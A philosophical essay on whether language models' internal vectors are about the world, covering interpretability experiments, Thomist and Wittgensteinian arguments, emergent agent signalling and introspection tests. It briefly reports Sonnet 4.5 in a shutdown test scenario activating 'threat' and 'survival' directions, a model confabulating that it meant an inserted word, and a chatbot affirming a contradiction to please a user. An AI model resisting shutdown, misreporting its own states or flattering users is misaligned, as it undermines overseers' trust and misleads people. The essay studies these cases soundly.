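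In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported much finer changes to later Claude models. They first had to find the right directions. A small change to the vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* alters the final vectors at that position and every later one. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand texts:

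J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects specific to a single text. They then combined J_ℓ with the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores, which gave one direction for each token. The direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

Researchers gave a language model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the vectors in the model's middle layers had a large component along the direction for "spider". The researchers then swapped each vector's strengths along "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, a vector with a strength of 5 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would now have 0.5 along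 "spider" and 5 along "ant". After the swap, the model answered "6".

Across fifty questions that needed an unspoken step like this, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers exchanged the answers directly, the change took effect only at later layers, so the model apparently arrives at spiders first and at eight afterwards. This counts against the possibility that the spider direction already contains a little of the direction for "8" and the exchange simply swaps one answer for another.

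They also exchanged "France" for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same exchange produced the right new answer for all three. Such exchanges worked much less reliably across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model does arithmetic with small numbers somewhere else, or the lens finds the wrong directions for them. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably gives an incomplete picture of what the model uses.

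Anthropic studied its own models here, but it also invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that exchanging contents like this "remains a dream for neuroscientists". In this respect the evidence is better than it is for rats, where researchers have mostly had to rely on correlations between firing and behaviour. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

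### Spiders, or sentences about spiders

The exchange shows that the model reaches "6" through a state connected with ants. That state could be about ants, or it could be about the word "ant" and the words that usually appear near it, such as "six". The method Gurnee and colleagues used to find the direction does not help decide between these, because they looked for whatever makes the model likely to produce the word.

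Williams explains why matching patterns also leave open whether a model's internal states are about the world. In some models, the vectors for "turquoise", "violet" and "olive" have roughly the same pattern of similarities as the colours themselves. But the way people write about colours also reflects how the colours are related. The model might be tracking only the writing, and its match with the colours would then be a by-product.

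So Williams asks whether the model exploits the match, as a rat may exploit the match between its place cells and a maze. He first asks whether the model's processing responds to the relations among its vectors. There is some evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that takes a model from a country to its capital. They extracted it from a question about Poland. Adding it to the model's states for other countries turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

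He then asks whether the match with the world explains the model's success. The answer depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a few weeks hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" during those weeks fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams thinks the model's training determines its task. The first stage favours whatever token came next, whether or not the sentence was true. But human raters mark an answer down *because* it is false, so a model trained on their ratings can acquire the task of getting the facts right.

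This seems only partly right, because raters can mark down only what they believe is false. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would train the model to say so. The connection with the facts is closer when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a robot picks up the sponge, since those outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Williams also suggests an experiment. In ordinary writing, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the common word pairs more closely, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance on its task. Chen and colleagues did something similar to the first half of this in 2023. They pushed a model's states for cities away from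 the cities' true coordinates, and the model got worse at identifying which countries the cities were in. But they did not test the effect of word pairs. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" also cannot show whether a model's states match the world or the text, because ants have six legs and texts describe them that way.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière appeal to learned functions to solve the *vector grounding problem*, Harnad's problem restated for models that work on vectors. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise their argument, training is a kind of selection because it stabilises the states that help the model do well. A state can thereby acquire the function of representing something, and it is in error when something else activates it. If the bridge direction survived training because it helps with the Golden Gate Bridge, then its activation in a conversation about the model's physical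 form is an error inside the model.

Here too, the direction's function might be to register that the *text* is about the bridge, but the pictures count against this. A photograph of the bridge and a Japanese sentence about it have no simple physical feature in common, and the obvious connection between them is the bridge. If we leave the bridge out of the account, we have to say that the direction means "these words, or those words, or pixels arranged like this", and so on through a very long list. The disjunction problem shows that correlations alone can't exclude such a list, but learning gives some reason to exclude it. One state for the bridge is useful in all these cases because they all concern the same bridge. This argument is weaker for a model trained only on text, though sentences in unrelated languages support a similar one.

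Theories based on learned functions have an odd consequence for models, as they do for Swampman. If a random number generator happened to print exactly the weights of a trained model, a computer running them would give the same answers as the original, but on these theories none of its vectors would be about anything. Landau and Keren point out that theories based on biological evolution alone have trouble even with the trained model.

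### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's *words* can refer to things without any of this. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. Her word refers to Peano because she picked it up from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model picks up the name in much the same way, because it, like the octopus, learns from words that people have already used to refer to things.

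This would explain how a model's words can be about one person rather than another who fits the same description. But a photocopy of a biography of Peano is also about Peano, and nobody thinks the photocopier contains a state that is about him. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about the words a model produces. Extending it to the model's vectors would require the further claim that a vector leads the model to produce "Peano" in something like the way a thought leads Lucy to say the name.

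Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even the words a language model produces have no meaning. They claim that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with examples of ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would probably say that Sita is wrong, even though her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention seems to determine what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to connect it with one of them.

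On their view, an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and the behaviour it explains, so Sita does not have to think about her intentions. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and the animal concept is what makes her speak. They think nothing comparable happens in a model, partly because the model gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

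That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers change it according to the context. Experiments on rhyme also suggest something rather like an implicit intention. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model began the second line, the direction for "fight" was already active, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so a state connected with the end of the line was already guiding the words leading up to it.

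Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is an intention only if the state has the right content, and that a model's vectors record only statistical relations among tokens. But their argument would then depend on already knowing that the vectors are not about the world, so it could not be used to show that they are not.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the objection that models lack the intentions that reference requires. They reply that any intention needed to borrow a word's reference must be very slight, perhaps just to take part in a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, so a speaker has to intend to keep the old reference. The example may show only that a new intention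 can break the link with earlier uses. A model that continues texts much as people do has not obviously broken that link.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it is a mistake to require a machine to have human intentions. On their view, a name a system uses refers to the main source of the information the system has stored with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If most of the information a model has stored with that name comes from a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to using one source for every occurrence of a name. Cappelen and Dever would do better to let context help determine the source, as it does when people use the name.

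Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument answers Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare models to photocopiers that pass on the meaning of what they copy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose writing has the same statistics as English but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on that writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. They infer that models are sensitive only to statistics that correlate with intelligibility, not to whether anyone could understand what they write. But the two men in Putnam's Twin Earth example were also alike inside, and each still referred to the liquid around him. An externalist can likewise say that the two models' words mean different things.

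Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers pretend the outputs have meaning, as they might if an ant crawling over sand happened to trace an English sentence. That explains why outputs would seem meaningful even if they were meaningless. But the ant's trail looks like a sentence by accident, while the model's "8" comes from a state that researchers can find, swap for another, and predict the result.

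### Who reads the vector?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model cannot know whether its vectors encode sentences, sequences of amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, since the same kind of network can process all of them. They are probably right that nothing in the network settles this. But a rat's hippocampus does not know that its cells stand for places either. Requiring such knowledge would treat vectors as Locke treated ideas and start the same regress.

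A model does not need to inspect its vectors to use them. When researchers write that later layers "read" a vector, they mean only that those layers calculate with it. No part of the model examines a spider vector to work out how many legs a spider has. The critique of the way of ideas therefore refutes the claim that the model knows about spiders by first being aware of the vector, but not the claim that the vector is about spiders.

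The critique also gives a reason not to accept a decoded label too quickly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the lens from outside the model, and the model never uses it. The lens gives them a list of words, which they interpret. When Sonnet 4.5, in a test scenario, read emails saying that it would be shut down, the list included "threat", "survival" and "destruction". Taken alone, the list shows which words the model was disposed to produce. The temptation to imagine a frightened mind behind them is an example of what Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

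A researcher can also decode something that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found the direction for "Spanish" active about equally often whatever they asked the model to do. When they replaced it with the direction for "French", the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a well-known author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so some other state must have kept it writing in Spanish. The researchers could decode "Spanish" in every case, but only some of the model's behaviour depended on the direction they decoded.

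They found the same thing with ninety questions like the one about the spider. For each question they built a probe for the unspoken step, such as China, by averaging the model's vectors over many texts that implied it. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in a typical probe lay along the directions the lens had found. Swapping this small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the small part fixed. So most of what would have helped a researcher detect China in the model had very little effect on the answer.

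Correlations can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of accidental correlations between a model's activity and outside properties grows with the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues also corrected for chance in earlier findings that large models come to organise information in similar ways, and much of the similarity disappeared. Some researchers had taken that similarity as a sign that the models were converging on the structure of reality.

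A state's meaning to a researcher therefore depends on what she can infer from it, while its meaning to the model, if it has any, depends on its role in the model and how it acquired that role. Keshet uses "meaning for the system" in a more demanding sense. He compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer has only malfunctioned, because its reading means nothing to it. Exchanging spiders for ants cannot show that a model has meaning of this kind, nor can recordings of place cells show that a rat has it.

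Anyone who thinks place cells are about places therefore needs a different reason to deny that a model's vectors are about spiders. The best reason is probably that the rat goes to the end of the maze and either finds food there or doesn't. A model trained only on text, by contrast, has never encountered a spider, and its success depends on what people have written and which answers they prefer. This reason is weaker for a model that has learned from whether its programs ran, or from whether a robot it controlled found the sponge.

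## Thomist and Wittgensteinian arguments about machines

Giving a language model a camera, a robot arm or a way to run programs weakens the objection that it has never had any contact with spiders. Many Thomists think that no such addition could make it understand what a spider is, because it would still be made of matter. Some followers of Wittgenstein argue instead that using a word means taking part in something people do together, and they doubt that a model does this.

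### Universals and matter

The main Thomist argument goes back to Aquinas. With a triangle as the example, it runs:

1. Someone who understands what a triangle is grasps something that is true of every triangle.
2. Anything material is particular. A triangle on a blackboard has a definite size and definite angles.
3. So no material thing, and no state of one, can be a grasp of what is true of every triangle.
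4. A computer and all its states are material.
5. So no computer understands what a triangle is.

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, supports the move from particular things to the third step by comparing concepts with mental pictures. A mental picture of a triangle has sides of particular proportions, while the concept covers all triangles. A person also knows the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, although his mental pictures of the two look alike.

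This shows that a concept isn't a picture, but not that it is immaterial. The printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to every triangle. Pasnau accuses Aquinas of a "content fallacy", inferring what a thought is like from what it is about, as if a thought about a red car had to be red. Feser replies that the thought itself applies to every triangle, and that it could not do so if it were material. But the ink is material and applies to every triangle too. A Thomist will say, correctly, that the ink gets its generality from people who understand it. The argument then needs a reason to think that all material things are like ink in this respect, and the fact that they are particular doesn't show this.

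### Ross on adding machines

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, tried to supply the missing reason. He appealed to how definite thoughts are, and he borrowed Kripke's function *quus*, which agrees with addition for small numbers and then departs from it. The argument is short, as Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, sets it out:

1. Formal thinking is always determinate.
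2. Physical processes never are.
3. So formal thinking is never a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and inferring by *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Ross says that when a woman adds 11 and 11, she does something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22. On his view, what she does also determines the right answer for numbers too long to write down. She may get a sum wrong and still be adding, but she would not be adding if what she did were equally a case of some incompatible function. Likewise, an inference that was only roughly *modus ponens* would not be valid.

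Ross argues that a calculator never does anything so definite. Every answer it ever displays will fit addition no better than it fits a function that gives *x* + *y* until the universe is 10⁴⁰ years old and *x* + *y* + 1 after that. Running it for longer won't settle which function it computes, because the two functions could always diverge after the run ends. Kripke's sceptic had concluded that there is no fact about which function is being computed. Ross concludes that the calculator computes neither, and that it "adds the way puppets walk".

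The obvious objection is that we can open the calculator and see that it has no part that responds to the date, which it would need to start adding one in the distant future. Ross allows that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, so an objector can ask why the wiring of an adder isn't one too. He answers that a description of a benzene ring mentions what the ring is made of, whereas addition is a pure function whose description mentions no materials.

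Kripke had a better answer, which Feser adopts. Whether a machine is working or malfunctioning depends on what it is supposed to compute. For example, a circuit that stores whole numbers from 0 to 255 returns 44 when given 200 and 100, because it drops 256 from the total. This could be an addition that failed because the result was too large to store, or the correct remainder when 300 is divided by 256. An engineer who knew the position of every transistor still couldn't tell which it was without knowing what the circuit is for.

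But she might be able to work out what the circuit is for from physical facts outside it. The philosopher Brian Leftow similarly suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might settle what a thought is about, even if the brain alone does not. Feser answers that this only makes the machine bigger, and that we can ask the same question about a machine the size of the universe. He adds Putnam's example of a dog's response to meat, which raises the same problem as the frog's response to flies, since anything else with the same smell, taste and nourishment would have fed the dog's ancestors just as well.

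A circuit's history settles more than this suggests. If a shop tried out many circuits and kept only those that gave correct totals for its bills, then 44 is a mistake, whether or not anyone designed the circuit. But no history rules out every rival function, since some differ from addition only after the universe is 10⁴⁰ years old. So Ross is right if every function that mathematicians can define is an equally good candidate. David Lewis denied this, holding that some functions are more natural than others and that a state means the most natural candidate that fits the facts. A Thomist can ask why naturalness should decide what anything means, and I don't know of an answer that would satisfy him. But scientists rely on something similar whenever they prefer a simple law to a contrived one that fits the same data.

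### Brains have the same problem

A human brain is also physical and has also done only finitely many sums. If Ross's argument shows that calculators don't add, it shows that brains don't either. Ross accepts this and concludes that, since people do add, their adding is not just something their brains do.

A materialist may reply that people only simulate addition too. Ross thinks this reply is disastrous, because it would mean that nobody, including the materialist, has ever reasoned validly. To deny that we add, we must also know exactly what adding would be, and that requires a thought as definite as the ones in dispute. We do mean addition by "plus", and I find Ross's argument convincing as a defence of the first premise.

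But it does not support the second premise, and it is hard to see how immateriality helps. Suppose an angel has done a million sums. Those sums also fit both addition and Ross's other function. If the angel still means addition, its lack of a body cannot be the whole reason. Thomists have to add that an act of understanding means what it does by its nature. Feser adds this, relying on the notion of formal signs in Poinsot, whom he calls John of St. Thomas. Ink marks have a chemical makeup apart from their meaning, so they might have meant something else, but Feser says a concept has no nature apart from its meaning. The sceptic therefore cannot argue that the same concept might have meant something else.

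Kripke called such a state "completely mysterious". Feser replies that a mystery is better than an incoherence. That is a fair reply, but a materialist can also make it, and hold that meaning addition is a basic feature of certain material systems. To rule this out, the Thomist needs Haugeland's claim that no piece of matter means anything by its own nature. That claim may be true, but arguments about *quus* do not establish it. Wittgenstein's followers reject both options. They think the woman means addition because she has learned to take part in an established way of calculating, not because of a special act or organ.

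Thomists accept that thinking needs a brain, and Aquinas already knew that injuries can stop people thinking. But they hold that a thought is not the same thing as the brain activity it depends on. Feser compares a thought to a written message, which smudging the ink can destroy even though the message is not the ink. Brain scans showing that thinking depends on the brain therefore cannot refute them. Nor can anything a machine writes, because on Ross's view a machine that always produced correct sums would still add only in the sense that a puppet walks.

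### Souls for chatbots

This makes it awkward to explain how we know that anyone else understands. Aquinas inferred what powers people must have from what they do. For example, people attribute general features to particular things, as in "this kettle is hot". Chatbots produce such sentences too, so someone could use the argument to conclude that they have immaterial minds. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came close to this when he said that the company's chatbot LaMDA might have a soul, and that it was not for him to tell God where to put souls.

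Aquinas thought that people get the concept of a horse by encountering horses and abstracting what they have in common. A model trained only on text has had no contact with horses, so a Thomist can argue that it lacks the concept. This argument is as strong as Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment and, like it, doesn't cover models that take in pictures. A Thomist can say that a model's calculations on pictures still aren't abstraction, but if his reason is that the calculations are material, he is relying on the argument from matter again.

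In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) lists five powers that he thinks language models and other physical systems will probably never have: insight into why something is true, insight into where one's own reasoning is leading, free will, access to necessary truths, and creativity that does more than recombine. He leans towards Augustine's view of body and soul as two things made for each other, but he offers his arguments to Thomists as well.

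His argument about insight takes *modus ponens* as its example. A model trained on good reasoning will learn the rule, but one trained on fallacies would learn a fallacy just as easily, so a model that is right is right only by accident. A student who has followed the proof that the rule is sound will never give it up, while further training on bad arguments would make a model abandon it.

This fits badly with language models' recent results in mathematics. They have solved hard problems, including some from FrontierMath, a collection whose makers keep most of it unpublished so that models cannot simply have learned the answers. A system that was right only by accident, like a stopped clock, would not solve such problems. A student's method can also be reliable even though a different education would have given her a different one, and the same is true of a model. Further training changes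 the numbers inside the model, so it should be compared to altering the student's brain rather than to showing her bad arguments.

Menuge could accept all this and still say that the model has no *insight* into its proofs, because it works only on the form of symbols. But this reply relies on Searle's premise, which the claims about accident and reliability no longer support.

Menuge's argument about a second power, knowing where instructions lead, is no stronger. A colleague of his once put two entries in an index: "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers see the joke and stop looking, whereas a looping program runs until something outside it intervenes. But a current chatbot given those two entries can point out that they lead nowhere, and a model that runs programs can stop one that has hung. People don't always know where instructions lead either.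 One procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. For decades, mathematicians could not say whether this procedure stops for every starting number. Menuge denies machines this power mainly because he thinks it requires self-consciousness. That would be a good reason if we knew that machines lack self-consciousness, but the loop examples don't show that they lack it.

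The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) grants that AI systems perform sophisticated tasks but denies that this amounts to thinking. It uses the old distinction between intellect, which grasps a truth, and reason, which works step by step from one truth to another, and treats both as parts of human intelligence. Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on AI* similarly argues that language models imitate "the outward marks of discourse" without the act of judgement that joins a concept to reality. Neither document bases its argument on what models fail to do, so better results in mathematics cannot refute either.

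Speaking in Rome in June 2026, Pakaluk (2026) said in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI cannot genuinely contradict itself. It can print "snow is white and snow is not white", and he reports getting one to affirm a contradiction when a user wanted it. He means that nothing happens to the AI when it affirms one. When Socrates shows Thrasymachus that his views conflict, Thrasymachus blushes. A person who finds a contradiction in his deepest beliefs may have to change his life, or become someone who avoids thinking about it. An AI, on Pakaluk's account, has no such life to change and no community before which it could feel ashamed.

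This difference between people and chatbots is real, but it concerns character more than aboutness. Thrasymachus's belief was already about justice before Socrates embarrassed him. Pakaluk also says that an AI aims only at predicting the next token, which is no longer true of models that developers have trained to produce proofs or programs that work. His deeper reason for denying that machines understand is the theory of formal identity again. He says that to understand a thing is to become one with it, and that an AI cannot take in an "essence". If that theory is true, he doesn't need the point about contradiction, which doesn't show that machines understand nothing without the theory's help.

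### The argument from signs

A Thomist can also start from Deely's three-term relation, in which one thing is a sign of another to somebody or something. According to a summary in the Lyceum Institute's *Theoretical Paper Index*, the article *Semiosis in the Machine* argues that AI systems only imitate such relations, through "degenerate triads".

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a triad degenerate if it is really a combination of two-term relations. If a man drops a coin and a woman later picks it up, three things are involved, but he hasn't *given* it to her. In the same way, the argument goes, a token in a prompt causes a vector and the vector causes another token, but nothing in this chain is a sign of anything else *to* the machine, and it is the people reading the output who complete the triad.

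This states the worry clearly, but a description that mentioned only causes would leave out any interpreter. Light from a bee's dance causes activity in another bee's nerves, which causes a flight, and that too is a series of two-term links. If the dance is still a sign of nectar to the second bee, this must be because of what the flight is for. A model's later layers also use a vector, and training kept the vector because that use succeeded. The Lyceum Institute instead bases the difference on the contrast between a living thing, which produces and maintains itself, and a mechanism, which gets its order from outside. It may be right that only living things can have signs, but its argument then depends entirely on this contrast, which needs its own defence. Not all of Peirce's followers would accept the contrast. *Sign machines* appeals to his doctrine that mind and matter are continuous,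 and rejects a strict division between thought and mechanical processes.

None of these arguments depends on the critique of ideas. A materialist can agree with Aquinas that the species is not what we know. The arguments from universals and from *quus* depend on immateriality, as does Pakaluk's if it rests on the intellect's union with its object, while the argument from signs depends on life. But Thomists do not think that aboutness in general requires immateriality. Feser points out that a dog's desire is directed at food, and that Aristotelians count this as wholly material. They also say that the head of a match is directed towards producing flame. A Thomist who denies that a robot understands what a sponge is could therefore allow that a material state might be directed at this sponge on this table. He might still object that a robot, unlike a dog, gets its ends from its makers.

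### Taking part in a language game

Wittgenstein compared speaking to playing a game, and used "language game" to mean an activity, such as giving orders or reporting an event, together with the words used in it. His followers can leave matter aside and ask whether a chatbot makes moves in a language game or only prints sentences that would be good moves if a person made them.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan gives the example of a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He thinks it is more accurate to say that the user has asked which words are likely to come next in human writing, rather than who first walked on the Moon. People learn to speak among other people, in a world they share, and he doubts that words like "know" and "believe" carry over to something that has only modelled the text people produce.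 He distinguishes a bare model from a larger system built around it, and allows that such words become more apt as a system perceives and acts. His description fits the first stage of training better than the later stages, in which a model can be penalised for a false answer even if that answer is common.

Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on how capable models are. Producing outputs that match a rule is different from following it, because someone who follows a rule can be challenged, corrected and asked for reasons. Someone who asserts something also takes on a commitment. When a person talks with a chatbot, Fenoglio argues, only the person enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and the output counts as a reason or a piece of information only if people treat it as one.

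A 2024 Canadian case illustrates the point about accountability. A tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline would also have had to pay if a clerk had given the same advice, but it could have asked the clerk why he gave it, and he might have felt bad about the mistake.

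Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a system takes part in a practice, since taking part is a position that people hold in the practice and not an ability. New benchmark results therefore cannot refute his argument, but this also narrows its conclusion. It establishes that nobody holds chatbots to their word, but not whether a vector inside one is about spiders. He leaves open whether a future institution might give an artificial system a position in a practice.

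An opponent can appeal to Wittgenstein too. He taught that a pupil understands "add 2" if he has learned to go on as we do and accepts correction when he doesn't, and that no further inner event makes this understanding real. A language model has learned from an enormous record of how people use words, developers and users have corrected it, and it goes on as we do in new cases. Someone who says that it lacks *real* understanding seems to be asking for the kind of hidden accompaniment that Wittgenstein told us to stop looking for. Fenoglio agrees that the argument against a private language does not by itself count against language models, and this seems right, since they learned public words from public uses.

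Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, defends a version of this view. He thinks that models *do* language without understanding it. His example is Wittgenstein's builder, who calls "slab!" or "block!" and has a child bring the stone. Wallis says the child needn't at first think of slabs as a kind of thing. It has learned to tell two sounds apart and to carry something different for each, and it may come to predict that a pyramid follows three blocks without knowing that the builder wants a tower. The adult assumes that the child thinks as he does, and treating the child that way teaches it to think like him.

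The example suits a robot better than a chatbot, since the child does carry the slabs. Wallis more or less says so when he explains that a model once recommended glue on pizza because it had never tasted any. The claim that correction in use is Wittgenstein's *only* standard also goes too far. In §360 of the *Investigations* he writes that we say only of human beings, and what is like them, that they think. He also connects words with whole patterns of life, so on his view nobody could teach a creature to report pain if it never winced or cried.

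I think the Wittgensteinian objection applies more to some of the words a model writes than to others. For "plus", the relevant practice is calculating, and a system that calculates, shows its steps and corrects a mistake when someone points it out does nearly everything we ask of a pupil. For "slab", the system would have to deal with slabs, or at least with pictures of them. Fenoglio's argument is strongest for "I promise", because a promise binds somebody, and a chatbot that prints "I promise" has nothing to lose by breaking its word.

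### A protocol that two agents invent

Researchers have also trained artificial agents that invent their own signals without copying a human language. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained two agents on a shared task that lasted ten steps. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's to do well. The agents could send each other any of seven signals, which had no meaning at first. They learned to use the signals through trial and reward, without being told which to use for what. After training, the signals mainly carried information about the sender's own state.

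An agent's state is hidden from its partner, so this might look like a private language. But it is hidden only in the way that a hand of cards is. The researchers can print out every state and every signal, and measure how much the second reveals about the first. For states *s* and signals *m*, the measure is:

I(S; M) = Σ *p*(*s*, *m*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *m*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*m*))]

Suppose there were two equally common states and two signals, and each signal went with the right state nine times in ten. The formula gives about 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the state every time. If the signals were unrelated to the states, it would give 0. A single signal from a set of seven can carry at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

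So the protocol does not meet Wittgenstein's definition of a private language, and would not meet it even if nobody had decoded it. It is closer to the language of the people in his example who talk only to themselves, which an explorer could learn by watching them. The explorer may still have to choose between translations, because a signal might mean "my state is 3" or "act as if my state were 3", and in a simple task both lead to the same behaviour.

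Unlike the diarist who wrote "S", the agents also have an outside check on their signals. If an agent sends the wrong signal, its partner acts wrongly and both lose reward, however things "seem" to either of them. Wu and Xiao added a second kind of feedback, an echo that returned each agent's own signal to it, sometimes altered. The agents learned to detect when the echo did not match what they had tried to send. To find out how much of this was learned, Wu and Xiao ran three tests. In one they replaced the echo with one from a different run of the task, in another they mixed up the inputs so that no line was marked as the agent's own, and in the third they let a sender's state change after it had sent its message.

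An agent can learn from the echo whether its signal got through, but not whether it was the right signal for its state. An agent that had chosen the wrong signal would still get back a perfect echo, like the man who buys a second copy of his newspaper to confirm the first. The real check is the partner's success or failure. Fenoglio would add that people wrote the reward, and his general view is that conventions among models count as norms only once people treat them as norms. But if a signal can mislead a partner and lose both agents their reward, there is already a difference between using it well and using it badly, which the diary could not provide.

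### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can report on themselves, somewhat as Wittgenstein's diarist tried to do. He recorded a model's internal activity as a vector while it processed a request about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average vector for requests about other words. He used the result as a vector for bread. He then told the model that researchers could plant thoughts in it, added the vector to its activity in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed a planted thought and what the thought was about.

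Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, reported the planted thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. When Lindsey had planted nothing, it hardly ever reported anything. In the successful trials, the model reported that something was there before it had named the concept, so it could not have worked this out by rereading its own answer. The order matters because a vector for bread also makes a model more likely to print "bread", which the model could otherwise have used as evidence.

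Later in 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. The model also named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, but did much worse when they changed the wording of the question. When they asked which of four strengths they had used, it answered correctly up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

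For the diarist, there was no difference between recognising the sensation and seeming to recognise it. In Lindsey's experiment, the model can seem to recognise a planted state and be wrong. If it answers "bread" and Lindsey's log shows that he planted the vector for "ocean", the answer is wrong, however confidently it is worded. The planted state provides this check only because other people can find out what it is. In this respect it resembles the sensation that goes with a reading on the manometer. The model also learned the word "bread" from public writing, so, unlike the diarist, it is not trying to give a sign its meaning by attending to something inside.

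In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer, such as "bread" in a conversation about a painting, and asked whether the model had intended it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also planted the vector for bread before the word appeared, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its claim to have meant the word was false, but the claim depended on a record of the model's earlier state that Lindsey could inspect and alter, whereas Wittgenstein's diarist has no record of what he meant by "S" except his present impression.

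Fenoglio holds that such results show only that a state inside the model affects a report about that state, which doesn't make anyone answerable for the report. That is correct, and a thermometer's reading also depends on its state. But the diary example was about meaning, and a report can be wrong even if nobody is answerable for it.

Researchers could copy the diary more closely by training a model to print "S" whenever they plant a certain vector that matches no English word. Nothing in that vector determines whether "S" also applies when they plant it at twice the strength or in a different layer, just as concentrating on a dull ache in the knee does not determine whether "S" covers a dull ache in the elbow. The researchers would decide this by choosing which answers to reward. If they rewarded nothing and kept no log, and the model went on printing "S", we would have no more reason to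 think it was getting anything right than we have in the diarist's case.
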